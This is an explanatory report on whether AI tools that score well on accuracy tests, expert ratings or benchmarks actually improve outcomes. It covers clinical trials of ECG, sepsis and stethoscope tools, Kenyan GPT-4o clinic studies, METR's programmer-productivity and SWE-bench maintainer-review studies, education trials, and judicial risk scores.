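A second Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), used a similar method for a narrower purpose. An on-screen alert told doctors who were not cardiologists that a patient's heart was probably pumping weakly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of nine deployed tools, reports that among 13,631 hospital patients, doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the others. Doctors also consulted a cardiologist about more of the high-risk patients in the alert group (29.3% against 23.5%).

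Deaths within 30 days were similar in the two groups (4.3% and 4.5%). The alerts led to about 27 extra diagnoses, while about 300 patients in each group died. Even if each extra diagnosis had prevented a death, deaths would have fallen by only 9%, too little for the trial to detect. Drugs for a weak heart also take longer than a month to show their full benefit.

Taj and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias. The researchers assigned patients to groups by record number. They also changed the definition of the main outcome and updated the trial's registration after data collection ended.

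### Warnings based on nurses' concern

A nurse who is worried about a patient checks on them more often, sometimes before the patient's blood pressure or pulse has clearly changed. The CONCERN early-warning system uses the timing and frequency of nurses' assessments to give the whole care team an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

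Earlier sections described a model's reliance on clinicians' worry as a weakness, because its predictions may only repeat what doctors already know. Here the model relies on the nurse's worry, which the doctor may not know about yet.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues published a trial of the system in April 2025. They randomized 74 hospital units in two US health systems, covering 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in the units with the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients, or about 120 fewer deaths in total if the groups were equal in size. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* adds that stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

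Patients who leave hospital sooner have less time to die there, so hospital deaths can fall even if nobody lives longer. This probably explains only part of the drop of more than a third, because an 11% shorter stay would reduce hospital deaths by only about 11% if the daily risk of death were constant. Counting deaths within 90 days, as in Taiwan, would avoid the problem.

Liu, a commentator for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, admired the results but advised hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting such a system, since a warning is of little use if there is no bed for the patient.

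An older American programme assigned specific people to respond. Its software scored patients on ordinary wards every hour, and nurses at a remote centre reviewed the scores and contacted the hospital's emergency team when they were concerned. Taj and colleagues report that among 43,949 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower at hospitals where the programme was running than at those still waiting for it. But the 19 hospitals did not start in random order, and those that started first may have been better organized.

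### An AI stethoscope that doctors seldom used

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a simple ECG for 15 seconds. Its software reports whether the patient seems to have a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation or a faulty heart valve. The researchers randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual. The practices had more than 1.5 million patients in total.

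After a year, practices with the stethoscopes had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others. Their diagnosis rate was 6% lower, with a confidence interval from 14% lower to 2% higher. There was also no difference in where patients received the diagnosis, although the researchers had hoped that family doctors would catch more cases before an emergency admission.

Doctors examined patients with the device 12,725 times, or about two or three times a week in each practice. At most 1.8% of registered patients had such an examination. If those patients had an average risk of heart failure, doubling the number of cases found among them would have raised the total by less than 2%. If their risk was three times that of other patients, the same doubling would have raised the total by about 5%. The trial could not have reliably detected either increase.

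Imperial College London's account, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf), reports that use of the device declined in some practices because it added steps to the examination and worked poorly with electronic records. It also reports that doctors found nearly twice as much heart failure, and three times as many irregular rhythms, in patients they examined with the device as in patients they examined without it. The researchers take this as a sign that the stethoscope works when doctors use it. But doctors chose which patients to examine with it, and they presumably chose people with breathlessness or other symptoms. They would have found more heart failure in such patients with an ordinary stethoscope too.

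An earlier US trial avoided the extra steps by running AI on ECGs that doctors had already ordered. Among 22,641 primary care patients, new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart rose from 1.6% to 2.1% (Taj et al.). The trial shows that how a result is delivered matters, but it too measured diagnoses rather than health.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis can kill within hours or days, and hospitals try to give antibiotics quickly, so early warnings seem a natural fit. But the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system that more than half of US hospitals had installed, performed poorly in a study cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis but raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures measure accuracy and don't show whether patients fared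 worse, but staff who get seven false alarms for every real one may well start ignoring the alerts.

Few researchers have studied what happens after a sepsis alert. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of systems for emergency departments, only three of 11 studies did so.

The best evidence comes from two randomized trials that Taj and colleagues describe. One of them, in a US emergency department, tested an AI that flagged patients to doctors and automatically messaged a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Over the next 28 days, the median patient in the alert group spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others, a difference in an outcome that matters to patients. Taj and colleagues rate the trial at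 low risk of bias, but it took place at a single hospital.

The second trial, in Thailand, compared an AI alert with a conventional alert based on fixed rules. The AI was clearly more accurate than the usual scoring systems, with an AUROC of 0.93. The proportion of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics was already only 50 minutes, which left little room for improvement, and it fell to 46 minutes.

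Larger studies report fewer deaths but are less reliable. The TREWS system monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* presents this as evidence that such alerts can help patients. But every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it doesn't show how patients would have done without one. Staff may also respond fastest when sepsis is obvious or the department is quiet. The comparison between patients British doctors examined with the AI stethoscope and those they examined without it has the same flaw.

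Another study compared deaths before and after two emergency departments introduced an alert called COMPOSER. Sepsis deaths were 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted they would have been without the alert (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The study had no comparison hospital, so other improvements in care could explain the fall. But patients got antibiotics sooner only when nurses responded to the alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, which is some evidence that the alert helped.

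### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares six of the randomized trials.

| Tool | How it reached staff | Change in care | Change in health |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG alert for risk of death | Text message to the doctor | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Fewer deaths within 90 days |
| ECG alert for a weak heart | Automatic on-screen alert | More cardiology consultations | No difference in deaths within 30 days |
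| CONCERN | Hourly score for the care team | Shorter stays | Fewer deaths in hospital |
| AI stethoscope | Doctors had to choose to use it | No more heart failure diagnoses | No sign of a benefit |
| US sepsis alert | Flag to doctors and message to a pharmacist | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner | More days alive and out of hospital |
| Thai sepsis alert | Shared display in the department | Antibiotics 4 minutes sooner | Main outcome was speed of treatment |

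The tools that improved health ran automatically on information the hospital already had, and sent the result to someone who could act on it within hours. They were also used for patients in immediate danger, whose health could benefit from a change in care before the trial ended. Accuracy does not explain why only some tools improved health, since the Thai alert was very accurate, and the stethoscope's algorithms had regulatory approval and had performed well in earlier tests.

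Delivering a result automatically doesn't help patients if doctors don't change treatment. Han and colleagues cite a trial in which AI identified patients with atrial fibrillation who were at high risk of stroke, but doctors prescribed no more anticoagulants. In a later Taiwanese trial listed by Ong and colleagues, AI readings of ECGs increased both diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and anticoagulant prescriptions. These increases may still not prevent many strokes, since implanted monitors in the LOOP trial tripled diagnoses and treatment without a clear benefit.

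The Chinese stroke trial randomly assigned hospitals treating 21,603 patients to work with or without a decision aid that used brain scans. Within three months, the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths was 26% lower with the aid (95% confidence interval 7% to 42%). Researchers know little about why these tools work, however. Ong and colleagues point out that none of the trials they reviewed analysed which changes in care led to better outcomes, so another hospital could copy the software and leave out whatever made it effective.

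Six trials are also too few to establish a rule, especially one suggested after the results were known. A direct test would use the same AI at every hospital but randomize the response to its alerts, for example by sending them to a dedicated nurse at some hospitals and only to the patient's doctor at others.

### The trials nobody published

The 81% success rate in Han and colleagues' review is suspiciously high. Researchers often plan trials to have 80% power, so this rate would suggest that almost every AI tool tested was as good as its supporters had hoped.

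Publication bias is a more likely explanation, since researchers and journals prefer to publish successes. If only half the tools worked, about 40 of 100 trials with 80% power would succeed and 60 would fail. If researchers then published all the successes but only about nine of the failures, the published success rate would be 81%. Choosing outcomes that are easy to improve could also produce a high rate without any missing trials. For example, a tool that draws boxes around polyps will usually help doctors find more of them.

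Conflicts of interest may also play a part. Four groups, three of them companies, ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials that Han and colleagues found. Half of the 16 unsuccessful trials in the review still reported a significant improvement in a secondary outcome. Some of those improvements may be real, but a trial that measures ten independent secondary outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the tool is useless.

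Ong and colleagues did not formally test for publication bias, because too few trials measured the same outcome. They included only trials published in English, and warn that researchers in non-English-speaking countries may be more likely to publish negative results in their own language. Large public trials such as TRICORDER are harder to hide, and TRICORDER's null result appeared in *The Lancet*. Small trials run by companies are a greater concern. Of the 34 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to a registered trial, only 12 had results on the register. Some of the other trials may not have finished, but patients and doctors can't tell whether the tool failed in those that did.

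## Do language models and AI outside medicine show the same gap?

Several experiments show the same gap, although some of their results are probably out of date because AI has improved. In Kenyan clinics, an assistant built on a language model reduced the errors that reviewing doctors found, but patients did not clearly do better. Turkish students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later test without it. Experienced programmers took longer with AI in early 2025, but today's tools probably save them time.

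Each field has its own equivalent of a patient-important outcome, and its own difficulty in measuring it.

| Field | Typical score | Outcome that matters | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Doctors' ratings of clinical notes | Whether patients recover | Most recover anyway |
| Programming | Automated tests of the code | Useful software for the time spent | Programmers report their own time and choose their tasks |
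| Teaching | Practice problems solved | What students can later do alone | A test shows only short-term learning |
| School dropout | Accuracy of the predictions | Whether more pupils graduate | Schools may not record how they responded |
| Courts | Accuracy of the predictions | Fewer crimes and missed hearings, without needless detention | Nobody sees what a detained person would have done |

### When the public asks a chatbot

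In a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, language models tested alone named the right medical conditions far more often than members of the public did when using them. Users have to describe the relevant symptoms and then recognize the right suggestion in the reply, and testing the model alone skips both steps. The gap could be smaller today because newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but higher scores on written questions wouldn't show that it had shrunk.

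Test questions also differ from the ones patients bring to a doctor. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench. About 92% were single questions with no follow-up. Only 5.5% were about managing a chronic condition, although such conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Malaria came up in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25. The researchers did not test whether models do worse on the neglected topics, so their counts show only where evidence is missing.

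### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025 Penda gave a random half of these clinicians access to AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. The tool responds with a green signal for no concerns, a yellow one with advice, or a red one that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

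*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the assistant. Doctors reviewed the notes from a random sample without knowing which clinicians had AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

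Patients' own reports did not clearly improve. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data, which left fewer than 8,000 in each group. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a difference this small would take about 24,000 in each.

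Even with perfect data, fewer errors might not have made much difference to how patients felt after a week. The reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet about 96% of the patients Penda reached said they felt better. Most of these errors therefore did not prevent a quick recovery, perhaps because many of the illnesses would have passed anyway. Some errors, such as missing a chronic disease, could still do harm later.

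The error ratings have weaknesses too. Two doctors who reviewed the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only modestly more often than chance. They also saw only the notes, which were longer in the AI group, and a clinician who writes a fuller note may get a better rating for the same care.

The researchers repeated the ratings with two language models as reviewers. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because a language model had also advised the clinicians. Clinicians who learn to satisfy one model's criteria will probably get better ratings from a similar model, whether or not their patients benefit.

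Some measures of what patients did afterwards were also misleading. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), possibly because they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that judged its staff by how few patients went elsewhere could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

The assistant had less effect in its first month, when treatment errors fell by 4%, a drop that could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. Penda had also made the software faster. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

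### The follow-up trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial at Penda, which began four days after the first study ended and followed patients much more closely. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant, which used the May 2025 version of GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients and lost track of fewer than 1%.

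The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and dying. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so it still depended partly on expert judgment. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing who had used AI.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. One had 329 in the AI group and 24 in the comparison group. Even so, this is weak evidence of a benefit, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and could be due to chance.

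The researchers estimate that the assistant prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one caused. They had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients in each group, allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician. Hospital stays and deaths were much rarer, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. The researchers report that a trial of such events would need more than 100,000 patients.

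Expert ratings again favoured the AI group. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But clinicians could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes, so better notes may not always have meant better care. The researchers found no improvement in the particular decisions they examined, such as antibiotics for fever or treatment for high blood pressure, though some of those comparisons involved few patients.

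Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72%. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the assistant.

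The effect may also have been small because some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the assistant in the earlier study. In that study, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. If they kept those habits, the second trial would have underestimated the benefit of giving the assistant to clinicians who had never used it.

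GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating their results as a fixed estimate of what AI can do. A newer model might catch more errors or give more convincing advice, but it would have little room to improve a two-week outcome that was good for 98% of patients. A better test might be to follow people with long-term illnesses for several years, or to study clinics with lower standards of care than Penda's.

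The assistant's one measurable advantage was that spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents per patient lower in the AI group, while the assistant cost about four cents per patient. That could make the assistant worth using even if patients recovered no faster, although the comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining it.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programmers' time is easier to study than patients' health, because a task takes hours and researchers can randomize each one. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, publicly available software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing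 a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

Between February and June 2025, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would think they had taken 80 minutes when they had taken about 119. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

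Some of the earlier experiments that found gains counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those numbers by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having programmers define the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Most finished work also went through the project's usual review, which limited how much time programmers could save by lowering quality.

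The programmers in the trial worked on code they knew very well, in projects with high standards. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. The programmers reported their own working time, although the researchers had screen recordings to check how they worked. The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed down this kind of programmer, but it doesn't show the same for beginners or people starting new projects.

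### Why newer coding tools are harder to test

The slowdown probably no longer holds. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (95% confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings are larger.

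One reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the programmer leaves those two out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10%.

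METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off people who expected to lose time by working without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did other work while waiting for an agent, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR considers the data unreliable and is changing the study's design. It may run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or give programmers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose.

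Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times as much as without AI.

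Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may add little to the project. Value is closer to the outcome that matters but harder for people to estimate.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the participants in METR's first trial. The two groups did different kinds of work, so both findings could be true, but there are other reasons to suspect that people exaggerate. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the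 people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers often measure AI's programming ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. The AI proposes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. In early 2025 the best models could solve about half of these problems, but programmers in METR's trial were slower with AI.

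METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) helps to explain this. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five models, along with human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR scored each model relative to that figure. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

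Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or broke other parts of the program, and others did not really fix the problem.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI, because the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after criticism. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

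A maintainer's decision is an expert judgment, so this study compared one kind of label with another. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches, which shows how variable that judgment can be. To measure outcomes, researchers would have to follow accepted patches and record how often they failed or how much work they caused later.

### Better practice, worse test results

In education, AI can improve the work students hand in while reducing what they learn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied this in high-school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Their randomized trial took place at a large Turkish school in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms, who had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*.

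Some students practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that answered their questions directly, others used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a third group practised without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports how the two chatbot groups did compared with the third.

| | Practice problems solved | Score on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
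| Tutor version | 127% more | No difference |

Both chatbots raised students' practice scores, the tutor version by a large margin. But neither helped them learn more, as measured by a test they took without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" and then did worse without it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning, much as METR's programmers misjudged AI's effect on their work.

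A test without AI is a much better measure of learning than practice scores, but it is still a surrogate, because it can't show whether students will remember the mathematics next year or be able to use it at work. Some people would also argue that students should learn to solve problems with AI, since they will have it later. That is a reasonable goal, but students still need enough mathematics to notice when the AI is wrong.

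AI doesn't always have this effect on learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. The ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help. The human-tutor group did not, but the two hint groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT's hints were better. Its results may differ from the Turkish results because people received prepared hints and could not ask a chatbot for the answer.

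A more capable model than GPT-4 would not necessarily help students learn more. If it solves more problems correctly, it may make it even easier for students to avoid doing the work. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combined earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5 on tests of reasoning. Both versions predate today's models. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of research suggesting that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. How the AI responds when students ask for the answer may matter more than how capable it is.

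### Dropout warnings without a plan

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used a statistical model to predict which pupils would drop out. The model used more than 40 facts about each pupil to produce risk scores for those in grades 6 to 9. The department said the scores could lead schools to step in and keep pupils from dropping out.

However, the department did not tell schools how to act on the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which draws partly on research by Perdomo and colleagues, adds that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response. Graduation is a clear outcome and schools record it well, so the department could check whether its predictions came true. But if graduation rates had stayed the same, the department could not have known whether schools ignored the scores or tried to help and failed.

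The scores may also have added little, since teachers can already see which pupils are often absent or failing their courses. The department could have tested whether the scores help by giving them to a random half of schools and recording how all the schools treated pupils at risk.

Other warning systems have done better. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Faria and colleagues, which suggested that such systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Both are surrogates for graduation, but they also matter to pupils in their own right. The benefit may not require AI, since a school could get a similar warning from a simple rule, such as flagging pupils whose average grade falls below a set level.

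### Risk scores for judges

In many US courts, when judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime. Researchers can check the prediction only for defendants whom the judge releases. Nobody knows what the others would have done if released, just as hospital records could not show how pneumonia patients with asthma would have fared at home.

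*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) shows how a randomized trial can get around this. The judge sees the score in a random selection of cases. On average, the cases with and without the score then have the same proportion of people who would commit a crime if released, even though nobody knows that proportion.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 140 commit a new crime and 560 do not. With it, the judge also releases 700, of whom 120 commit a new crime and 580 do not. So with the score, the judge must have detained 20 more people who would have committed a crime and 20 fewer who would not. Researchers can therefore tell that the score improved the decisions without knowing what any particular detainee would have done.

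This requires that the score affects people only through the judge's decision. Comparing the judge with an AI that decides alone is harder, because there is no outcome to check when the AI would have released somebody whom the judge detained. Without further assumptions, researchers can only calculate a range for the AI's errors.

The outcome is also recorded imperfectly. Missed hearings are easy to count, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, people there will look more dangerous than people elsewhere who behave the same way, much as patients who often see doctors have more of their strokes diagnosed.

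*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported preliminary results from a trial of one such tool. Showing the judge the tool's scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though there were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. Because the tool is not a language model, advances in AI since 2020 don't make these findings obsolete, but the findings also can't show how judges would respond to a modern system.

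The researchers also asked which decisions would have been best, and concluded that the tool's recommendations might be too harsh unless a community considers missed hearings and new crimes far worse than unnecessary detention. With more accurate predictions, the community would still have to decide how to weigh these harms.

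## When are labels enough, and when is an outcome study needed?

Labels are enough when a new test or AI finds the same kind of case as the existing method, doctors respond to its results in the same way, and earlier trials have shown that treating such cases helps. Researchers need an outcome study when the new method finds a different kind of case, because the earlier trials may not apply to those patients. They can sometimes estimate the benefit from existing evidence instead, but every such estimate depends on an assumption that may be false.

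### When accuracy is sufficient

Lord, Irwig and Simes published criteria for this choice in 2006. As Bossuyt summarizes them, accuracy studies are enough if the new test is about as sensitive as the old one and is either safer or more specific. Doctors then treat the same patients as before, and the gain is a less risky procedure or fewer false alarms.

If the new test is more sensitive, doctors will treat extra patients. The existing treatment trials enrolled only patients whom the old test detected, so their results may not apply to the extra ones.

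| New test compared with the old one | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Equally sensitive, and safer or more specific | Accuracy studies |
| More sensitive, but the extra cases are of the same kind, or treatment works equally well across the range of disease | Accuracy studies and existing treatment trials |
| More sensitive, and the extra cases are different or may be | A randomized trial |

Two tests with equal sensitivity can still find different patients, so researchers have to give both tests to the same people and compare who tests positive on each.

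The benefit of a more sensitive test can depend on the kind of case it finds. Staub, Lord and colleagues, in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, give the example of testing for blood clots in the lung, where a CT scan of the lung's arteries detects milder disease than the older lung scan. Suppose that anticoagulants prevent three-quarters of deaths from clots but cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients. They then prevent more deaths than they cause only among patients whose risk of dying from an untreated clot is above 1.3%. Patients with large clots are well above that risk, but those with tiny clots that only the CT scan can show may not be.

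A test that clears more people raises the opposite worry, that some of them will be ill. Staub and colleagues discuss a rapid blood-clotting test for use during surgery, which could spare patients unnecessary plasma transfusions. A falsely reassuring result should do little harm, because an anaesthetist who sees heavy bleeding will give plasma anyway. The researchers who had studied the test's accuracy still wanted a trial to confirm this, and one was under way in 2012.

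In *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation*, Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt (2009) suggest applying such criteria by first imagining the ideal trial of the new test, then working out which parts of it existing evidence can replace.

### What the test is for

The evidence needed also depends on where the test fits into a patient's care. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, describe three roles for a new test. A replacement takes the place of an existing test. A triage test comes before the existing test and decides who needs it. An add-on comes after it, often for only some patients.

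| Role | Medical example | AI example | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | MRI instead of an X-ray with injected dye for spinal cord injuries | Software instead of a second radiologist for most mammograms | Does it find the same cases? |
| Triage | A checklist that decides who needs an ankle X-ray | ECG software that picks patients for a heart ultrasound | Whom does it wrongly clear? |
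| Add-on | PET after other scans have found no distant spread of a cancer | Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy | Are the extra findings worth treating? |

A triage test can be useful even if it is less accurate than the test that follows. For example, the Ottawa ankle rules are a checklist that only has to identify people who are very unlikely to have a fracture. To evaluate it, researchers can focus on patients whom it clears but whose X-rays look abnormal, since it would miss their fractures.

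For an add-on test such as PET, researchers can study patients whose earlier scans were clear and check only the positive PET results. This counts the extra true and false positives at much lower cost than checking everyone, but it doesn't show whether finding the extra true positives helps patients.

A test's role can change as its cost falls. Bossuyt and colleagues observed in 2006 that most centres used PET only as an add-on because it was expensive, while some had begun to use it at the start of testing. AI's role can change in the same way, because running a program on another ECG costs almost nothing. A hospital might buy software to replace a cardiologist's reading of ECGs from patients with symptoms, then run it on everyone. The software would be as accurate as before, but it would now find disease in people whom doctors would never have tested. Cheap, widespread thyroid scans led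 to overdiagnosis in South Korea in this way.

### Estimating the benefit without a trial

Researchers who can't run a trial have several other options.

| Method | What researchers do | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Linked evidence | Join accuracy studies to existing treatment trials | Treatment works as well in patients the new test finds as in the trials |
| Decision model | Simulate testing, treatment and later health | The simulated patients and doctors behave like real ones |
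| Change in management | Count how often the test changes treatment | The changes make patients healthier |
| Net benefit | Weigh true alarms against false ones | Doctors act on the results, and the weights reflect what treatment achieves |

#### Linked evidence

Australia has used linked evidence longer than most countries. In this method, assessors estimate how accurate a test is, how it changes treatment, and what that treatment does for patients. Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC), which advises on public funding, adopted the method in 2005 and still includes it in its *Guidelines for preparing* (2024).

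Merlin, Lehman and colleagues (2013) reviewed 89 of MSAC's evaluations in *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests*. Almost all used this approach, but only 61% traced the evidence all the way to patients' health. The others usually stopped earlier for the reason Lord, Irwig and Simes give: the test found the same kind of patient as before, and doctors already knew that treating those patients worked.

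Assessors reported difficulties in 22 of the evaluations. The most common was an imperfect reference standard, followed by tests that found a new range of disease. A third concerned patients whose test ruled out the suspected disease. For example, if a blood test rules out heart failure in a breathless patient, something else is causing the breathlessness, and the value of the test depends partly on how soon doctors find that cause. A randomized trial would include that patient's outcome, but linked evidence normally follows only people with the disease.

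Each link also adds uncertainty. Suppose a test finds ten extra cases per 1,000 people, doctors treat half of them, and treatment lowers each patient's risk of death by ten percentage points. The test then prevents 0.5 deaths per 1,000. If each of these three estimates could be half or double the true figure, the real benefit could be from about 0.06 to 4 deaths per 1,000. The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but even two errors of that size in the same direction would change the result fourfold.

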